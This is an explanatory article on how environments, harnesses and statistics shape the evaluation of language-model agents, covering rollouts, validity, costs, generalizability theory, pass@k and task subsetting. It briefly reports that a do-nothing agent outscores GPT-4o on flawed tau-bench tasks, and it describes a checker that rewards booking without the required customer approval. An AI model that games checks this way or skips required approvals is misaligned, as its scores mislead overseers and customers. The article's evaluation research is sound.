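# How environment design shapes the evaluation of language-model agents

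## What an interactive evaluation is made of

A language-model agent is a language model with software that lets it act over many steps, such as running commands on a computer, clicking through a website or changing records in a company's database. People test agents by giving them a task in an environment and checking what they achieve. The environment is everything the agent acts on and observes: files, services, websites, simulated people, and the rules for how these change. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. The checker is the program, test suite or judging model that decides whether a rollout succeeded (many papers call it a "verifier" or "grader").

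Interactive evaluations differ from older question-and-answer tests such as MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, in which the evaluator writes every input in advance and the answer to one question doesn't affect the next. In an interactive test, each action changes what the agent sees next. An agent that deletes a file will not find it later, and two agents that word a search differently get different results, which affect what they do next. The evaluator therefore cannot write all the inputs beforehand and has to supply a system that can respond to whatever the agent does. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also warns that in agent tests "mistakes can propagate and compound", so one early mistake can make the agent fail the whole task, whereas a wrong answer in an exam affects only one question.

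### How interactive tests arose

Before 2023, researchers mostly tested language agents in text games with a small fixed set of actions, or on simplified web pages. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2023) introduced 812 tasks on four kinds of working website: a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content-management system. The best agent tested, which used GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks, while people completed 78.24%. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu et al., 2023) tested 27 models in eight environments, including a Linux command line, an SQL database and a card game. Its 1,091 test tasks require about 13,000 model calls, roughly as many as all of MMLU, because each task takes 5 to 50 turns.

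SWE-bench shows the change of method most clearly, because it began without interaction. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected 2,294 bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects on GitHub. A model receives the report and the code as it stood before the developers fixed it, and has to write a patch (a file of line edits). The patch resolves the task if at least one of the project's own tests that failed before the developers' fix now passes, and the tests of existing behaviour (a median of 51 per task) still pass. In the first experiments, a search program picked files that shared words with the report, and the model read them and wrote one patch. Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the tasks this way. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, instead gave a model an interface for browsing the code, editing it and running programs, and it resolved 12.5%.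 The tasks and tests were the same, but the models were different, so the gap does not measure the effect of interaction alone.

In June 2024 Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, released τ-bench, which added a simulated user to the evaluation. According to *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2026), the agent talks to a language model that plays the customer, and has to resolve the request with a company's tools while following that company's written policy. All the scores above are out of date. Anthropic reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people checked by hand, models went from 40% to over 80% in a single year.

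### The environment as a decision process

Researchers define such tests with a formalism from reinforcement learning, the partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the full definition. The table explains its main elements, using an airline's service desk as the example. The last column shows which of the files and programs released by an evaluator contain each element.

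| Element | Meaning | At the airline desk | Practical counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| State *s* | Everything true of the environment at one moment, seen or unseen | The whole booking database and the customer's private wishes | Environment |
| Action *a* | Anything the agent may do | A tool call, or a message to the customer | Tools |
| Transition *P*(*s′* given *s*, *a*) | The probability of each possible next state | A booking removes one seat from the flight | Environment, through the code of the tools |
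| Observation *o* | What the agent gets to see after an action | Search results, an error message, the customer's reply | Tools |
| Reward *r* | A number that scores what happened | 1 if the final database is right, otherwise 0 | Success criteria stored with the instruction |

"Partially observable" means that the agent never sees the state itself. One of AgentBench's environments is a knowledge graph, a store of linked facts, with over 45 million entities and 3 billion facts, of which the agent sees only what its queries return. It therefore has to act on the history so far, *h*ₜ = (*o*₀, *a*₀, *o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ). A policy, written π, is a rule that turns each history into probabilities for the next action. (Li and colleagues also put past rewards into the history, which makes sense for training. An evaluator normally withholds the reward until the rollout is over.)

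In training, the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. A typical test gives a single reward of 0 or 1 at the end, so if that reward counts in full, a policy's expected reward equals its probability of success. A leaderboard percentage is an estimate of that probability, averaged over the tasks.

The definition leaves the designer a lot of freedom. WebArena's transitions are deterministic, so the same click in the same state always has the same effect. Transitions are usually not deterministic when the environment includes a simulated user, because a language model can answer the same question in several ways. The same state can also be observed in different ways. WebArena can show the agent a page as raw HTML, a screenshot or a compact list of the page's elements.

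*UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) brings seven existing benchmarks into one format with three parts: instruction, tools and environment. This format is closer to what evaluators ship than a formal decision process is, because evaluators don't write out the transition probabilities of a website. The instruction holds the text of the task and the information the software needs to run and check it. The tools are the functions the agent may call. "Environment" here means the files, running services and references to outside resources. In the decision process, the term also covers the behaviour of the tools and the simulated user.

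The agent is not part of the triple. It consists of the model and the harness, which is the software that prompts the model, passes on its tool calls, manages its memory and handles errors. Many papers call the harness a scaffold. The harness determines how much of the history reaches the model and what happens to a badly formed tool call, so Li and colleagues' identification of the policy with the model's parameters is too narrow for an evaluation. In UniACE, Zhu and colleagues accordingly treat a score as the result of the model, harness and environment together, and they found that the ranking of two models can reverse under a different harness.

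### One rollout from start to finish

In an invented example task, a customer wants to fly from Lisbon to Oslo before noon on 14 May, with one checked bag, for at most €200, and has a €200 voucher. The airline's policy requires the agent to state the full price and get the customer's approval before booking anything.

The evaluation software first sets up the environment by loading a fresh copy of the booking database, which lists three flights that day: one at 07:30, sold out; one at 10:15, with four seats at €165; and one at 15:40, with nine seats at €120. A checked bag costs €25. The copy has to be fresh because a booking left over from an earlier rollout would change the seat counts and make this a slightly different task.

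The harness then assembles the first prompt from the airline's policy, a description of each tool and the customer's opening message. The simulated user, which writes that message, has a private script with all the customer's wishes but at first asks only to get to Oslo on 14 May. The agent will learn about the noon limit, the bag and the budget if it asks.

In its first step, the agent calls the flight search and writes the date in words. The tool accepts only numbers, so the environment returns an error, which the harness passes to the model. A stricter design could end the rollout here. Liu and colleagues list an invalid format and an invalid action among the reasons an AgentBench run can end. In this design, the mistake uses up a step. The second call has the date in the right format and returns the three flights. The agent now has new information, but the database has not changed.

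In step three the agent asks the simulated user about times and luggage, and the user replies with the noon limit, the bag and the budget. In step four the agent offers the 10:15 flight at €190 in total and asks for approval, which the user gives. In step five the agent calls the booking tool, and the database changes for the first time. It gains a reservation, the flight goes from four free seats to three, and the voucher drops from €200 to €10. In step six the agent tells the user that the booking is done, and the user ends the conversation.

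Throughout the rollout, the harness counts steps against a limit, say 20, as in the UniACE experiments. This rollout took six steps. An agent still searching at step 20 would have failed and scored zero, whether it was one step from the booking or nowhere near it.

The last part, the checker, compares the final database with a reference database, which the evaluator can produce by replaying a known correct series of actions from the same starting copy. The reservation, seat count and voucher all match, so the reward is 1. The checker ignores the agent's closing message. Anthropic likewise distinguishes the transcript, in which an agent may write "Your flight has been booked", from the outcome, which is whether the reservation exists in the database.

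Suppose instead that the agent had skipped step four and booked the 10:15 flight without stating the price. It would have broken the airline's policy, but a checker that compares only databases would give it the same reward, because the final database would be identical. Yehudai and colleagues similarly criticize τ-bench because its end-to-end measures overlook policy violations.

### Validity and reliability

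*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) names two conditions that must hold before we can infer an agent's ability from its score. Task validity holds when an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity holds when the checker reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. If either condition fails, the inference from score to ability is unsound.

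τ-bench supplies a failure of task validity. In 38% of its original airline tasks the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the right result is an untouched database. An agent that returns empty responses passes all of these, and Zhu and colleagues found that it scored higher than an agent built on GPT-4o. (This was one fault among several: *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page of Princeton's agent leaderboard, counts 24 tasks out of 50 with known problems, and Sierra has since repaired tasks in this domain.) Outcome validity fails in SWE-bench Verified when a project's tests miss an unusual case and a wrong patch passes them.

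"If and only if" also rules out undeserved failures. If a bug in the search tool hid the 10:15 flight to Oslo, a capable agent would fail, and the task would be invalid. If a second morning flight suited the customer equally well but the reference database allowed only the first, correctly booking the second would score 0 because of a fault in the checker.

A measurement is valid if it measures the right thing, and reliable if it gives the same result when repeated. The agent that returns empty responses will score 38% on those airline tasks every time, so its score is reliable but doesn't measure skill with airline tickets. A valid task can also give an unreliable result if an evaluator runs it only once. An agent that succeeds three times out of four will sometimes fail that single run, and a reader who sees only the failure will underestimate the agent. More rollouts make the result more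 reliable, which is why Anthropic advises running several per task, but they don't fix a faulty checker, because it makes the same mistake every time.

The reliability of a measurement is different from the dependability of the agent. An agent that succeeds in 75% of rollouts will succeed in three independent rollouts in a row only 0.75³ ≈ 42% of the time. This inconsistency is a property of the agent that matters to anyone deploying it to customers, and an evaluation with enough rollouts can measure it quite reliably.

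### Fixed environments and the claims people want

Much of the case for a fixed environment is about reliability and cost. Zhou and colleagues hosted their own websites because live ones block automated visitors and change their content and settings without notice, which makes it hard to fairly compare agents tested at different times. In their checklist, Zhu and colleagues tell benchmark builders to freeze the environment on the day of release. Li and colleagues add that real settings are expensive, sometimes dangerous and impossible to repeat. An airline could hardly let an experimental agent rebook a real passenger a thousand times, but a small database can be copied for each trial at almost no cost. Starting two agents from identical copies also rules out differences in the database as the reason one does better over many rollouts.

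The drawback is that a fixed environment contains only what its builders put there, and they choose partly by what they can check. WebArena's builders chose its four kinds of website after looking at about 200 examples from their own browsing histories. SWE-bench began with about 90,000 proposed code changes and ended with 2,294 tasks. One of its filters kept only fixes that came with changes to the project's tests, because the automatic checker needs those tests. The benchmark therefore leaves out bugs for which nobody wrote a test, however common they are in a programmer's work. Later versions cover a wider range. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists some for Java and other languages, for bug reports with images and for new features, but each of these is also a fixed environment.

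People who read evaluation scores usually want to know how an agent will perform in a setting that nobody has run. An airline, for example, wants to know how an agent will treat its own customers, under its own fares, next month. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* illustrates how much scores can change with the setting. On its customer-service tasks, text models without extended reasoning succeeded about 54% of the time. Voice agents from three companies succeeded 31–51% of the time over a clean audio line, and 26–38% with accents, background noise, a poor connection and callers who interrupt. Sierra had to build and run a second environment to measure that drop, because more rollouts of the text version would only have made the 54% estimate more precise.

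## Why more tasks do not always make a result more general

### What rollouts cost

A rollout needs at least one model call per step, and in a harness that keeps the full history, each call also resends everything that came before. If every step adds 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), then over 50 steps the model reads 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 50,000 tokens, or about 1.3 million, although the finished transcript has only 50,000. Providers charge less for text the model has already read. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 at its highest effort setting cost $3.76 per task on the company's index of benchmarks. It would have cost about $5.16 without a recent cut in the price of re-read text.

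The most detailed public cost figures come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which a group at Princeton runs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 rollouts with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000, or $1.84 per rollout. The group varied the model, the harness and the benchmark because earlier results were hard to compare. Only two of the nine benchmarks had earlier results for four or more of these models in the same harness. The group's software spreads the work over hundreds of virtual machines and finishes in hours instead of weeks, but model providers still charge for every token. The group left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, because they expected that run to cost about $20,000.

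In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) collected the costs of 242 HAL runs, which totaled about $46,000. In each run, one agent attempts every task in a benchmark, usually once each.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks | Median cost per run | Highest cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Repairs Python projects | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduces results from published papers | 45 | $66 | $510 |
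| GAIA | Answers questions that need web searches and files | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
| Online Mind2Web | Carries out tasks on live websites | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |
| SciCode | Programs scientific calculations | 65 | $67 | $625 |
| τ-bench Airline | Serves simulated airline customers | 50 | $22 | $180 |
| USACO | Solves programming-contest problems | 307 | $56 | $276 |

The medians add up to $790 for one agent on all seven. The highest costs are several times the medians, partly because model prices differ so much. Claude Opus 4.1 cost 150 times as much per input token as Gemini 2.0 Flash. The harness also affects cost. On Online Mind2Web, Kapoor and colleagues paid $171 for GPT-5 in one harness and $1,577 for Claude Sonnet 4 in another, and the two scores were two percentage points apart. In 21 of 36 comparisons, paying for a higher reasoning-effort setting did not improve accuracy.

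These evaluations are still expensive with newer models. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists June 2026 prices for three frontier models in the OpenHands harness. One run of all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks cost between $715 and $935. GAIA cost $122 with GPT-5.5 and $1,305 with Claude 5, and a version of SWE-bench with images cost up to $2,270. For a set of simulated robot tasks, *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports estimated costs per task of $12 with Claude Sonnet 5.5, $18 with Opus 5.5 and $60 with the older Opus 5, which succeeded least often. The same survey warns that a published budget may cover only the run that produced the result and leave out abandoned runs.

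### Generalizability theory

Whether extra rollouts are worth running depends on what an evaluator wants to conclude from the score. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, comes from the study of educational and psychological tests. Classical test theory treats a score as a true value plus a single error. Generalizability theory separates the error by source, such as the raters, the test items or the occasion, as *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains.

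An analysis starts with the object of measurement, which is what the scores should tell apart. The facets are the conditions that could have been different. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial, describes the aim as finding out how far a score generalizes to other conditions that the researcher would find equally acceptable. Suppose an airline must choose a language model now, and its engineers will build a harness next year. The object of measurement is the model. Tasks and harnesses are facets, because the airline would equally have accepted a test that used other bookings and another harness.

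The analyst then estimates how much of the spread in scores comes from each source (the variance components). A hard task lowers every model's score without changing the ranking (a main effect), whereas a task that suits one model changes the ranking (an interaction). Anyone who only needs the ranking can therefore ignore main effects, provided that all models face the same conditions, but someone who needs the score itself has to count both main effects and interactions as error.

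The reliability coefficient is the wanted variance divided by the sum of the wanted variance and the error variance. It runs from 0 to 1 and equals the squared correlation between the measured scores and the scores the models would get on average over all acceptable conditions. If both kinds of score are normally distributed, an evaluation with a coefficient of 0.75 ranks two randomly chosen models correctly about 83% of the time. This falls to about 73% at a coefficient of 0.44 and about 63% at 0.15, compared with 50% by chance.

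### The formula for ranking models

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to 29,923 HAL rollouts on 1,117 tasks, with 54 models and 13 harnesses. (A model run at two reasoning-effort settings counts as two models.) The data have large gaps because only nine models appear on all nine benchmarks, and 11 of the 13 harnesses appear on just one benchmark.

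For each benchmark, they describe the probability *p* that an agent solves a task by its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 0 at a 50% chance and about 1.1 at 75%. The log-odds are the sum of an average level and six deviations. Three belong to the task (I, for "item"), the model (M) and the harness (A, for "agent scaffold"), and the other three to the pairs IM, IA and MA. The IM deviation, for example, is positive if a model does better on a task than its general ability and the task's difficulty would predict. Each kind of deviation follows a normal distribution around zero, and the analysis estimates its variance. The reliability of a ranking of models is then

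reliability = var(M) / [var(M) + var(IM)/*n*ᵢ + var(MA)/*n*ₐ + residual/(*n*ᵢ*n*ₐ)]

- var(M) is the variance between models that persists across tasks and harnesses, which is the signal.
- var(IM) is the variance that arises because particular models suit particular tasks.
- var(MA) is the variance that arises because particular models suit particular harnesses.
- The residual is everything specific to one model on one task in one harness, including luck. On the log-odds scale it has the fixed value π²/3, about 3.29.
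- *n*ᵢ is the number of tasks, and *n*ₐ the number of harnesses in which each model attempts them.

The variances of I, A and IA are missing because they shift all models alike.

Suppose, using invented values, that var(M) is 1, var(IM) is 2, var(MA) is 0.5 and the residual is 3.29. With 50 tasks and two harnesses, the error is 2/50 + 0.5/2 + 3.29/100 = 0.04 + 0.25 + 0.033, so the reliability is 1/1.323, or 0.76. Most of the error comes from the harness term, which does not depend on the number of tasks.

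| Tasks | Harnesses | Rollouts per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 0.85 |
| 25 | 4 | 100 | 0.81 |
| Endless | 2 | Endless | 0.80 |

Doubling the tasks and doubling the harnesses take the same number of rollouts, but doubling the harnesses raises reliability far more. With two harnesses, reliability cannot exceed 1/1.25 = 0.80, however many tasks are added. A design with 25 tasks and four harnesses exceeds 0.80 with only 100 rollouts per model, though someone has to supply the two additional harnesses.

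The result depends on the variances. If var(MA) were only 0.02, the original design would reach 0.92, doubling the harnesses would give 0.94, and doubling the tasks would give 0.96, so adding tasks would help more. A similar limit appears when language models grade the answers. According to *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), if judges disagree about which system is better, only adding judges reduces that disagreement, and adding test items does not.

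### What the HAL data show

The HAL data look more like the version with the large harness term. The table gives Hardy and colleagues' estimates for ranking models, for ranking models with an unlimited number of similar tasks, and for ranking fixed systems, each of which is one model in one harness.

| Benchmark | Models | Models, endless tasks | Fixed systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.841 | 0.892 | 0.972 |
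| SciCode | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.975 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 0.628 | 0.683 | 0.987 |
| τ-bench Airline | 0.572 | 0.669 | 0.944 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 0.543 | 0.552 | 0.993 |
| USACO | 0.375 | 0.377 | 0.994 |
| GAIA | 0.318 | 0.325 | 0.990 |
| AssistantBench | 0.182 | 0.210 | 0.935 |
| Online Mind2Web | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.974 |

The same rollouts give a very reliable ranking of fixed systems but, on most benchmarks, a rather unreliable ranking of models. For a system, differences between harnesses and the fit between model and harness count as signal, because the buyer gets the harness along with the model. The formula for systems therefore has var(M) + var(A) + var(MA) in the numerator, and every error term in it shrinks with more tasks. An airline that plans to deploy exactly the agent that HAL tested can use the last column, at least for tasks like HAL's. If its engineers will write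 a new harness instead, it needs the first column.

Adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.097, with the largest gain on τ-bench Airline. On Online Mind2Web, which already has 300 tasks, the gain would be 0.005.

Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well the order of the models in one harness agrees with their order in another. This coefficient ranges from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. Harnesses also affect which tasks get solved. Across the pooled benchmarks, the analysis gives an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more with the harness than with the model. A harness can thus gain some tasks and lose others while its total score hardly moves. (The reasons belong to the section on the harness.)

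The scores themselves are less reliable than the ranking. An unusually easy set of tasks that helps every model equally leaves the ranking unchanged, but it introduces error into a claim such as "this model solves at least 70% of such tasks". In the invented example, suppose the variance is 4 for tasks, 0.6 for harnesses and 1 for their interaction. With 50 tasks and two harnesses, the reliability is then 0.58 for the score and 0.76 for the ranking. On the real data, Hardy and colleagues found that scores were less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks, with score reliability near zero on several. They advise against using HAL scores as absolute measurements of a model.

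### Spreading the same tasks over more benchmarks

If the goal is to rank models on agent work in general, not on one benchmark, the benchmark becomes a facet too. The formula then gains the error terms var(BM)/*n*_b and var(BMA)/(*n*_b*n*ₐ), where B stands for benchmark and *n*_b is the number of benchmarks. The task terms now depend on the total number of tasks across all benchmarks, so spreading the same number of tasks over more benchmarks reduces the benchmark terms without changing the task terms.

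Hardy and colleagues project that drawing tasks from nine benchmarks instead of one raises reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Their fitted standard deviations are 0.78 for models, 0.36 for the fit between model and harness, 0.52 for the fit between model and benchmark, and 0.55 for the three-way combination. The signal is the variance between models, which is 0.78 squared, or 0.61. With one harness, the two benchmark terms add 0.57 of error variance if all the tasks come from one benchmark, and 0.06 if they come from nine. A rough calculation with 450 tasks then gives reliabilities of 0.46 and 0.75, close to the published projection. Pooling benchmarks doesn't help someone who only wants to know which model is best at repairing Python code, because it averages away differences between benchmarks that may be what that person needs to see.

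Pooling also saves money, because each of the nine benchmarks needs fewer tasks when they are combined. The full set of HAL runs cost over $47,000 at the leaderboard's prices. A balanced design would reach comparable reliability for about $19,000, roughly 60% less. Hardy and colleagues report a larger saving, 83%, for a design that uses about 14 tasks per benchmark and costs $8,144. Part of that saving comes from accepting a slightly less reliable ranking, since the design aims at a reliability of 0.71. They also drew random subsets of the real tasks 500 times. With 15 tasks per benchmark, the rank correlation with the full ranking averaged 0.93, but a model moved by about four places on average, and the top model changed in 17% of the draws.

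They also compared their estimates of model ability with four benchmarks not used in the analysis: BFCL v4 (calling functions), Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work), the full SWE-bench Verified and τ²-bench (customer service). For the last two, they first removed the related HAL benchmark. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of models the same way and 0 if they agree on half the pairs. The average τ was 0.789 for their estimates and 0.463 for a plain average of HAL scores.

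The improvement appears on all four benchmarks, but the samples are very small. The largest improvement was on τ²-bench, which had only six models. The estimates ordered 14 of the 15 pairs of models correctly and the plain average ordered 10, a difference of four pairs. All four 95% intervals for the improvement include zero. A combined analysis of 52 observations gave 0.632 for the estimates and 0.430 for the plain average, with overlapping intervals. The check covers only the estimates of model ability, not the projected ceilings or savings. Some of the improvement may come simply from correcting for differences in which benchmarks and harnesses the models ran on.

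### How firm the estimates are

The formula implies a ceiling if var(MA) is above zero and the number of harnesses is fixed, because adding more tasks cannot remove the error by itself. The height of that ceiling on a given benchmark is much less certain, because HAL used only two or three harnesses per benchmark.

USACO is the extreme case. Its 13 models and two harnesses appear in only 14 combinations, so just one model ran in both harnesses. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, only two did. When each model has run in a single harness, the data cannot separate a difference between two models from a difference in how well that harness suits them. The analysis still produces an estimate because it starts from a prior, a range of values assumed to be plausible before any data are considered, and this prior allows for large harness effects. The 0.375 for USACO may therefore reflect missing data more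 than any observed change in the ranking. Online Mind2Web is a better test, since ten of its 13 models ran in both harnesses.

The harnesses are not a random sample either. Most benchmarks pair a general-purpose harness with one or two built for that benchmark, and two harnesses of the same kind might give more similar results. Kapoor and colleagues withdrew one of the τ-bench Airline harnesses after discovering that its prompt contained examples from the benchmark, yet Hardy and colleagues still list it among the three they analysed. The leaked examples may explain part of the harness effect on that benchmark.

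The intervals are correspondingly wide. The agreement of 0.151 between harnesses on Online Mind2Web has a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577, so the harnesses might produce unrelated rankings or fairly similar ones. Even on CORE-Bench Hard, the best case, the interval runs from 0.631 to 0.947. In a separate analysis of four harnesses and four safety benchmarks, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.251 for a combined safety score. The interval is also wide, from 0 to 0.879, and the paper concludes that the data are insufficient to determine whether such a score should inform deployment decisions.

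The gain from pooling also assumes that the nine benchmarks are like random draws from a larger population of equally informative ones, but the HAL team picked them from four areas of work, and they are far from equally informative. When Hardy and colleagues removed CORE-Bench Hard and refitted the model, the pooled reliability fell below about 0.67. The $8,144 design has a target reliability of 0.71, so it depends heavily on that benchmark. A second dataset, with 13 benchmarks of three to eight tasks each, shows the same general pattern, which supports the direction of the effect more than its size. The projections also leave out the work of setting up a new benchmark, which Kapoor and colleagues estimated took up to a person-week before their software existed.

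The estimated benefit of adding tasks also depends on the statistical method. The main analysis attributes 1–11% of the variation within a benchmark to particular models suiting particular tasks. A method based on distances between results, which Hardy and colleagues ran as a comparison, attributes 40–57% to it. That figure is probably too high, because the method has no residual term and so counts unexplained variation as part of this effect. If the true share is well above 11%, though, adding tasks would help more than the main results suggest.

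Finally, var(M) depends on which models are compared. A benchmark that easily separates a weak model from a strong one may not separate five strong ones. HAL's models span a wide range of ability, so a ranking of only the current leaders could be less reliable than the table indicates. Hardy and colleagues recommend estimating the reliability again whenever the set of models changes.

### Repeating the same task

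HAL mostly ran each combination once, so the residual includes an agent's inconsistency on a single task. Separating that inconsistency from the rest of the residual requires repeated runs, which is why *Ask Which, Not How Good* used three per combination.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two harnesses on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They repeated each of 12 configurations ten times, for a total of 60,000 rollouts. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Half of the configurations used temperature 0, at which a model should always choose the most likely next token. Their scores still varied because the software that runs the models rounds numbers and groups requests differently from one occasion to the next. Two rollouts often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens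 and then reached different solutions. An improvement of two or three points in a single run may therefore be luck.

Two measures describe how an agent behaves over several attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. If an agent has solved a task in *c* of *m* rollouts, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*)/C(*m*, *k*)  and  pass^k = C(*c*, *k*)/C(*m*, *k*),

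where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The evaluator then averages over the tasks. At *k* = 1, both measures equal the ordinary success rate.

Suppose two agents attempt two tasks four times each. Agent X solves one task every time and the other twice, while agent Y solves each task three times. Both have a success rate of 75%. With *k* = 2, there are six ways to choose two rollouts from four. On X's harder task, one of the six pairs contains two successes and one contains two failures, so pass^2 is 1/6 and pass@2 is 5/6. Averaged with the task it always solves, X gets a pass^2 of 58% and a pass@2 of 92%. On each of Y's tasks, three of the six pairs contain two successes and none contains two failures, so Y gets a pass^2 of 50% and a pass@2 of 100%. A programmer who can test each patch and try again would prefer Y, while an airline that wants every customer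 with the same request to get the right booking would prefer X.

In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on a first attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). If it had the same 34.4% chance of solving every task on each attempt, these figures would have been about 88% and 0.5%. The model must therefore solve some tasks almost every time and others almost never, and extra attempts help mainly with the tasks in between.

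The number of repetitions an evaluator needs depends on the size of the difference they want to detect. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents on a single task, detecting the benefit of a model upgrade took about 21 rollouts of each version, and telling the agents apart took between 39 and 113. Scores on an individual task can vary widely between rollouts. On an expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), the same Qwen model scored 0.80 in one rollout and 0.10 in another.

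However, repetition is a poor way to improve a ranking of models across harnesses. In the invented example with 50 tasks and two harnesses, endless repetition could at most remove the residual term of 0.033, raising reliability from 0.76 to 0.78. Repetition is also expensive. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that running everything in HAL's original evaluation eight times would cost about $320,000. By April 2026, HAL's leaderboard had grown to 26,597 rollouts, and its maintainers had paused evaluations of new models to work on reliability.

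## Which conclusions survive when fewer tasks are run

Evaluators can save money by running a new agent on only some of a benchmark's tasks and using those results to predict the full result. The prediction relies on older agents that have attempted every task. Their results show which tasks are hard and how success on a few tasks relates to success on the rest.

### Predicting scores and predicting rankings

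An evaluator may want to predict each agent's score on the full benchmark, or only how the agents rank. Suppose three agents would score 30%, 40% and 50%, and the predictions are 40%, 50% and 60%. The predicted ranking is right even though every predicted score is ten points too high.

The usual measure for scores is R², which is 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared distances between the true scores and their mean. Here that is 1 − 300/200 = −0.5. Perfect predictions give 1 and predicting the mean for every agent gives 0, so these predictions are less accurate than using the mean each time. The usual measure for rankings is Spearman's rank correlation (ρ), which compares only the agents' positions. Here ρ is 1, which means the predicted ranking matches the true one exactly.

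### How much information a task carries

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, gives each test taker an ability θ and each item (here, a task) a difficulty *b*. In its simplest version, the probability of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*)).

An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time.

If *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the log-likelihood of one result is *y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*). On this curve, *p* changes with θ at the rate *p*(1 − *p*), so the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to θ simplifies to *y* − *p*. This slope determines how far a result moves the estimate of ability. An agent with a 95% chance will usually succeed, and the slope is then only 0.05. A failure would move the estimate a lot, but it rarely happens. The variance of the slope is the Fisher information, the standard measure of how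 much a result contributes to an estimate:

information = *p*(1 − *p*).

The information a task gives about an agent's ability is 0.25 if the agent's pass rate on it is 50%, 0.21 at 30% or 70%, and 0.0475 at 5% or 95%. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Twenty tasks at 50% give a total of 5 and a standard error of 0.45, and it would take about 105 tasks at 5% to get the same standard error. Adding up information assumes that, among equally able agents, success on one task does not predict success on another, which may not be true of twenty bugs from the same software project.

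### The mid-range rule

Ndzomga turns this into a simple rule, which keeps the tasks that between 30% and 70% of past agents solved:

1. Collect the results of past agents on every task. Five to ten agents are enough to start, and about 15 give a stable selection.
2. Calculate each task's pass rate.
3. Keep the tasks from 30% to 70%. If fewer than a tenth of the tasks qualify, widen the band to 25–75%, and then to 15–85%, where the information is still at least half its maximum.
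4. Run new agents on the kept tasks only, and rank them by their average.
5. Run the full benchmark occasionally, and select again if ρ between the two rankings falls below 0.75.

In this invented example, five agents have attempted eight tasks.

| Task | A | B | C | D | E | Pass rate | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | No |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 80% | No |
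| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% | Yes |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 60% | Yes |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 40% | Yes |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% | Yes |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% | No |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | No |
| **Full score** | 88% | 63% | 50% | 38% | 13% | | |
| **Score on kept tasks** | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% | | |

The four kept tasks rank the agents in the same order as all eight, but the scores are more spread out. If a buyer required a score of at least 70%, agent B would pass on those four tasks but fail on the full benchmark.

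In this example, the rule would misjudge some new agents. One that solved all eight tasks would tie with A. Another that solved only tasks 3 to 6, failing even the two easiest, would also tie with A, although its full score would be 50%.

### How well the rule worked

The agreement in the table is weak evidence, because the tasks were chosen using the same five agents. Ndzomga therefore always selected tasks without using results from the test agents. The data came from seven HAL benchmarks, with 13 to 38 agents each, and from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 command-line tasks and results for 101 agents in 23 harnesses. The study compared six selection methods under five validation schemes. For each scheme, the table gives the result of the best method on each benchmark, averaged over benchmarks, and the average over all methods.

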